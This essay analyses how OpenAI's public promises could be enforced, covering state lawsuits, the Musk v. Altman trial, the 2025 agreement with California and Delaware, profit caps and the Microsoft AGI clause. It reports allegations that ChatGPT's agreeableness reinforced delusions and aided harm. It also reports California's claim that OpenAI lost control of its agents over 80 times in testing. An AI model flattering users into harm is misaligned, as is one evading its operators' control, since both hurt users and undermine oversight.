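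Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it harms people. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and other protections for teenagers.

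BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that the states have sued under consumer protection laws. OpenAI might argue that "safe" is puffery, too general to be false, since people call cars safe even though some crash. The states would do better to compare specific statements, such as a description of how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, with real conversations. Users can keep records of those conversations, so this evidence is much easier to obtain than a developer's security logs.

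| Action | Legal basis | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's accusation about risk tiers | SB 53 | A public allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible deception or unfairness | Investigation, with demands served in October |
| Eight states against OpenAI | State consumer protection laws | Lawsuits filed in October, with the allegations still to be proved |
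| California against OpenAI | Alleged deception and public nuisance | Lawsuit filed in November, with the allegations still to be proved |

Lawsuits over harm to consumers can cost far more than a fine under SB 53. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

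California's own suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and also calls the company a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean air or safe roads. To win on this claim, Bonta would need to persuade a court that testing powerful models without adequate safeguards is such an interference, which is far from certain. But he would not need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, so the company could not defend itself by showing that it had promised very little.

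## Turning a promise of broad benefit into terms that can be enforced

Suing OpenAI over its central promise, that AGI will benefit all of humanity, would be much harder than suing it over a specific false claim about its safeguards. Other developers make similar promises. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all name humanity as the beneficiary.

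If a court gave an auditor every OpenAI document and complete data on everyone's lives, the auditor would still have to decide whose benefit counts, how to measure it and what to compare it with. If AI raises the yearly income of one billion people by $5,000 and of six billion by $100, but lowers that of another billion by $500, the world is $5.1 trillion a year richer, the typical person gains $100, and one person in eight is worse off. OpenAI's mission does not specify which of these facts matters.

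It is just as unclear what the outcome should be compared with. If a rival would have released an equally good model six months later, OpenAI only brought those gains and losses forward by half a year. Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose a clinic treats 100 extra patients because a model reads their scans and a nurse acts on the results. If either the model or the nurse had been missing, the clinic would have treated none of them. Each therefore made a difference of 100 patients, which adds up to 200. The auditor already knows everything that happened, so more evidence can't fix this, and somebody has to choose a rule for sharing the credit.

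Developers can describe benefit more specifically than OpenAI's mission does. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's purpose into five goals, one of which is that everyone shares AI's benefits, and gives examples of progress. One example is that Anthropic's model Claude helps the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a full day. That claim has a beneficiary, a measure and a baseline, so a journalist could check it with the office. But a faster report doesn't show that patients recovered, and Anthropic chose the examples.

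### What charity law can enforce

A private trust normally needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, such as the founder's grandchildren. Charity law relaxes this rule, so a charity may serve the poor of a city, or even humanity, and a state official acts on their behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, that official is Attorney General Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries she represents as "all of humanity". California Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities that hold assets in his state, including OpenAI's nonprofit.

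Members of the public generally can't sue a charity just because it exists to help them. If they could, anyone in the world could sue OpenAI, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. California lets a charity's directors and officers sue, and its Attorney General can authorise others to do so in the public's name. Donors may have a case if they gave money for a specific purpose, but they have to prove that they attached that condition.

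The usual questions for an attorney general are whether the directors acted loyally and carefully, and whether they used the charity's assets for its purpose. The attorney general does not have to show that humanity is better off. A director who sells the charity's patents cheaply to his own company has broken his duty even if the sale helps millions of people. If a project fails despite the directors' honesty and care, they have usually broken no duty. Enforcement therefore depends on conduct, which records and witnesses can help establish, rather than on an outcome that cannot be traced.

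A charity's mission is easiest to enforce while the charity runs the business itself. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) explained that the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's mission because the nonprofit directly controlled the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation may choose profit over purpose, so the two lawyers feared that the attorneys general would end up supervising a nonprofit with no power to act on their judgment. They also urged OpenAI to define in the new company's charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. When OpenAI restructured four months later, it left the mission unchanged.

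### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million, tried to enforce its purpose as a donor. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that they had used his donations to build a business that abandoned the original mission. He wanted the court to move up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

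After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

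Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the case depended on when the breach happened and when he knew of it. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives each side's dates. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit company in 2019, both well before the August 2021 cutoff. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. Those limits were one of OpenAI's most definite promises, yet even people who followed the company closely disagreed about when they ended. Not For Private Gain treats them as lasting until the 2025 restructuring.

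William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, denied that the verdict was a technicality. He said Musk had delayed his claims to use them against a competitor. Deadlines for filing claims exist partly to prevent this, and partly because memories fade and people lose documents. Musk's lawyers said he would appeal.

However, a deadline for suing works badly against slow change. Suppose a charity shifts another 10% of its effort from its mission to private profit each year, and a court would find a breach once the shift reached 50%. A donor who notices after one year has until the end of the fourth year to sue. By then the shift has reached only 40%, so the donor would lose on the merits. It reaches 50% a year later, when the donor is out of time. If the charity had shifted 20% a year instead, it would have reached 50% after two and a half years, leaving the donor another year and a half to sue.

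Courts can soften this result, for example by starting the limitation period later or treating each new act as a separate breach, but a donor can't be sure they will. Attorneys general have more time. California's has ten years to bring such a case, so in the example Bonta could sue long after the donor's deadline had passed. A promise with a date avoids most of this difficulty. If a developer promises to publish a model's weights by 1 March, everyone knows on 2 March whether the limitation period has started.

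Musk's suit produced some evidence that others can use. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public had no other way to learn this, although the committee's power is central to OpenAI's agreement with the state.

### The agreement with California and Delaware

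OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it changed the plan after pressure from both attorneys general. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI accepted conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Jennings announced nearly identical ones the next day.

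The strongest condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Kolter's committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Outsiders can check some of the terms easily, but others depend on documents that only the attorneys general receive, or on judgments that nobody can test.

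| Term | Who can check it | What the public knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the Charter | Anyone | It was on OpenAI's website |
| Within a year, have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Anyone | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
| Publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward the mission | Anyone can look for the report, but nobody can measure the progress | OpenAI had published none by September |
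| Give the safety committee a contractual right of approval | The Attorney General, who receives the contract | The contract was not public |
| Give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | The Attorney General | No known event had required notice |
| Hold regular meetings with the Attorney General's office | The Attorney General | Nothing about their timing or content |
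| Consider only the mission on safety and security | No one, fully | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| Have a majority of independent directors on the company's board | No one, since that board decides who is independent | Several directors' business ties to OpenAI |
| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No one, since the term sets no standard | OpenAI's protections, and lawsuits that call them inadequate |

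Even the term about the second director is ambiguous. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on that board, and "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was not a director then. His appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires only two directors who are not on the company's board. Few people would call his appointment a breach, since both versions have the same purpose.

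The duty to consider only the mission is far more important and harder to check. Suppose the committee approves a model the week before a rival's launch. Its minutes may record a careful discussion of safety, but they can't show whether the members were also thinking about the rival. The attorneys general could compare the committee's reasons with the evidence it had, and look for a pattern of decisions that always gave in to commercial pressure. Such a pattern would be useful evidence, but they would still be inferring the members' motives.

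Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the terms in September. It rated the company compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, which mostly meant that it had found no public evidence of a breach. It rated the company potentially noncompliant on three and partly compliant on one, and could not yet judge the other three. One of the five compliant ratings relied on Kolter's trial testimony, so advocates who knew the agreement well could confirm only four of the 20 terms without the help of a trial.

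If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the Attorney General can sue in San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no penalty. Users and donors are not parties to it, so they would struggle to enforce it. The Foundation owns enough shares to sue the company's directors under Delaware law for neglecting the company's public purpose. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people deciding whether to sue would be potential defendants.

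Bonta's November lawsuit names both the Foundation and the company, but he does not need to prove a breach of the 2025 agreement to win it. The lawsuit suggests that an attorney general's access has limits. The agreement entitles his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations, and he later used subpoenas as well. Yet the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public material and redacted messages. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

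OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had found, and he described OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in as "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### The critics' report card

A year after the restructuring, the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's conduct and concluded that, on the nonprofit's control, OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The report card is very probably the work of a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. The readable part of the site's case names no author, but it refers to "our" letter of May 2026 to Bonta and quotes a sentence from it about the board's lack of safeguards. EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta a letter that month, and its press release, the Economic Security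 Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), makes the same point in almost the same words.

EyesOnOpenAI represents more than 60 Californian civic groups and wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. It campaigned against the original restructuring and has asked Bonta to revisit the deal. Its report card is advocacy, and each criticism in it is worth checking against the agreement.

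The charge about conflicts of interest has merit. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that any director put private interests first, but the company's board itself decides which relationships compromise a director's judgment, so its finding of independence offers little reassurance.

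The report card overstates other charges. It says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The term actually requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and does not mention the committee. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a strong right on paper, but directors who sit on both boards may never raise a disagreement. The report card also treats the removal of the word "safely" from a tax filing as a change of mission during the restructuring, but the agreement preserved the mission in the nonprofit's legal charter.

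When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two formal delays are some evidence against this, but the public can learn little from them without knowing which models were delayed or why.

OpenAI rejects the premise behind these criticisms. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that an earlier petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. After the Musk verdict, Savitt described OpenAI as a mission-driven nonprofit. The attorneys general defended the deal when they made it. Jennings said it put safety first and left OpenAI with one of the world's largest nonprofits. Bonta said in the California Department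 of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he secured ensured the proper use of charitable assets and that "safety will be prioritized". He sued OpenAI a year later, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety.

### Counting money instead of benefit

A developer can also promise something easier to count than benefit, such as a share of its profits. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it limited how much investors in its new for-profit arm could earn. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* puts the limit at 100 times the initial investment. At that limit, someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. If the $10 million returned only 20 times as much, the investor would keep all $200 million.

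The profit cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich, which is also when investors would have had the most reason to remove it. In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without caps. In the restructuring, the nonprofit exchanged its right to profits above the caps for a larger ordinary stake. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that put the nonprofit's old stake at about 2%. Its new stake was 26%.

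Whether the public gained depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the caps, so suppose that the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits and all profits beyond that.

| OpenAI's total profits over time | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
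| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these figures, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until profits reach about $1.3 trillion, and worse after that. The caps were meant to protect against AGI concentrating enormous wealth in one company, and the nonprofit gave up most of that protection, though a charity might sensibly prefer the safer deal. There is a precedent for a larger stake. Ebrahim notes that when Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health plan, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation.

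The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Directors who used their power to halt a dangerous model would also delay their own charity's gain from the warrant.

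The Foundation's stake benefits people only when the Foundation spends it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience without saying when it would pay out the money. The following March, the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so the planned minimum was about 0.5% of its value. A private foundation with the same stake would have to spend about 5% a year, or about $10 billion.

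The Foundation has some excuse. It made its first full-time hires only that March, its wealth consists of shares in an unlisted company, and a new charity that rushed out $10 billion might waste much of it. It could still publish a minimum amount to pay out each year and a date for paying the full amount. Outsiders could then check whether it was making those payments and whether it was covering costs that the company would otherwise have paid. Not For Private Gain raises this second concern about a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation helped to fund the programme, while several technology companies appeared to contribute from their businesses.

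### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes a more general arrangement. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away a growing share of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. As with income tax brackets, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely.

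Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. World output is $100 trillion, and the company makes $2 trillion in a year:

- On the first $100 billion, it owes nothing.
- On the next $900 billion, it owes 1%, or $9 billion.
- On the remaining $1 trillion, it owes 20%, or $200 billion.

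The total is $209 billion, about 10% of its profits. A company that made $150 billion, far more than almost any business earns today, would owe only $500 million.

An accountant could check nearly every step of this calculation, and a court could order the payment if the company had signed a contract with someone entitled to enforce it. The company could still reduce its reported profits by moving them to an affiliate or spending heavily on data centres, so the contract would need strict accounting rules. The company would also owe nothing while it made a loss, even if its products were already putting people out of work.

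The payment also would not in itself amount to broad benefit. If the company divided the $209 billion equally among eight billion people, each would get about $26. A fund that spent it all on vaccines for poor countries could do far more good but would reach fewer people. Somebody would have to choose between these uses, and the company would pay the same amount either way.

### Access and price

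In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI describes a different goal, to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Access is easier to measure than benefit. Outsiders can test whether the free version works in Chad, compare it with the paid one and track the price. OpenAI could make the goal enforceable with a specific promise, for example that free users will always get a model no more than six months behind the best one on sale. A customer could show a breach by asking both models the same questions.

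But people can have access to a service without benefiting from it. A translator may have a free account and still lose her living to the same model. Someone without a reliable internet connection gains little from a free service. A company could also meet a target for user numbers by making its chatbot hard to stop using, which is another form of the multitask problem. Access is worth promising, but the company would also need to track harms and who suffers them.

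| Substitute | What someone could check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Payments above a published cap | Everything that happens before profits reach the cap |
| The Foundation's stake | The number of shares and their estimated value | Whether anyone receives the money |
| Spending pledge | Grants, dates and recipients | Whether the grants work |
| Windfall Clause | Audited profits and payments | Harm that comes before large profits, and how well the money is spent |
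| Access and price | Who can use which model, and for how much | Lost jobs, misuse and people who gain nothing from access |

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Several of OpenAI's promises depend on the arrival of AGI. Its contract with Microsoft once did too, and billions of dollars for both companies depended on what the term meant. Willison (2026) traces how the contract's AGI terms changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

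The clause protected the public as well as OpenAI's business interests. Not For Private Gain explains that the clause left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market if selling it would be bad for humanity. But under the Charter's definition of AGI, the two companies could have argued for years about which work counts as economically valuable and whether a system that needs occasional help outperforms a person.

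| Date | What would end Microsoft's rights or payments | How it could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The arrival of AGI | No precise public test |
| 2023 agreement, as *The Information* later reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | A forecast of profits, under terms the companies kept secret |
| October 2025 | A declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which independent experts verify; some research rights end by 2030 regardless | A panel's decision, or the calendar |
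| April 2026 | Fixed dates in 2030 and 2032 | The calendar |

The 2023 profit test had a number, but applying it meant predicting how much a system could earn. It also had little to do with the Charter's definition. A narrow product that sold very well might pass, while a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might appear to fail. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to want someone else, in this case the expert panel, to confirm any declaration. The panel still had to apply a contractual definition that the public could not read.

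In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The new terms are much easier to enforce because they run to fixed dates, which nobody can dispute. They do nothing to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control, but that protection had already ended in the 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI gave Microsoft rights that extended to AGI.

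Fixed dates suit the licence because both companies mainly needed to know how long they would be paid or could use the technology. They would not suit OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safer project that comes close to AGI, since nobody knows when that might happen. OpenAI could instead use the panel for that pledge and give it a published test, such as a list of tasks that a rival's system must complete without help. The panel could then announce that the test had been met even if OpenAI wanted to keep competing.
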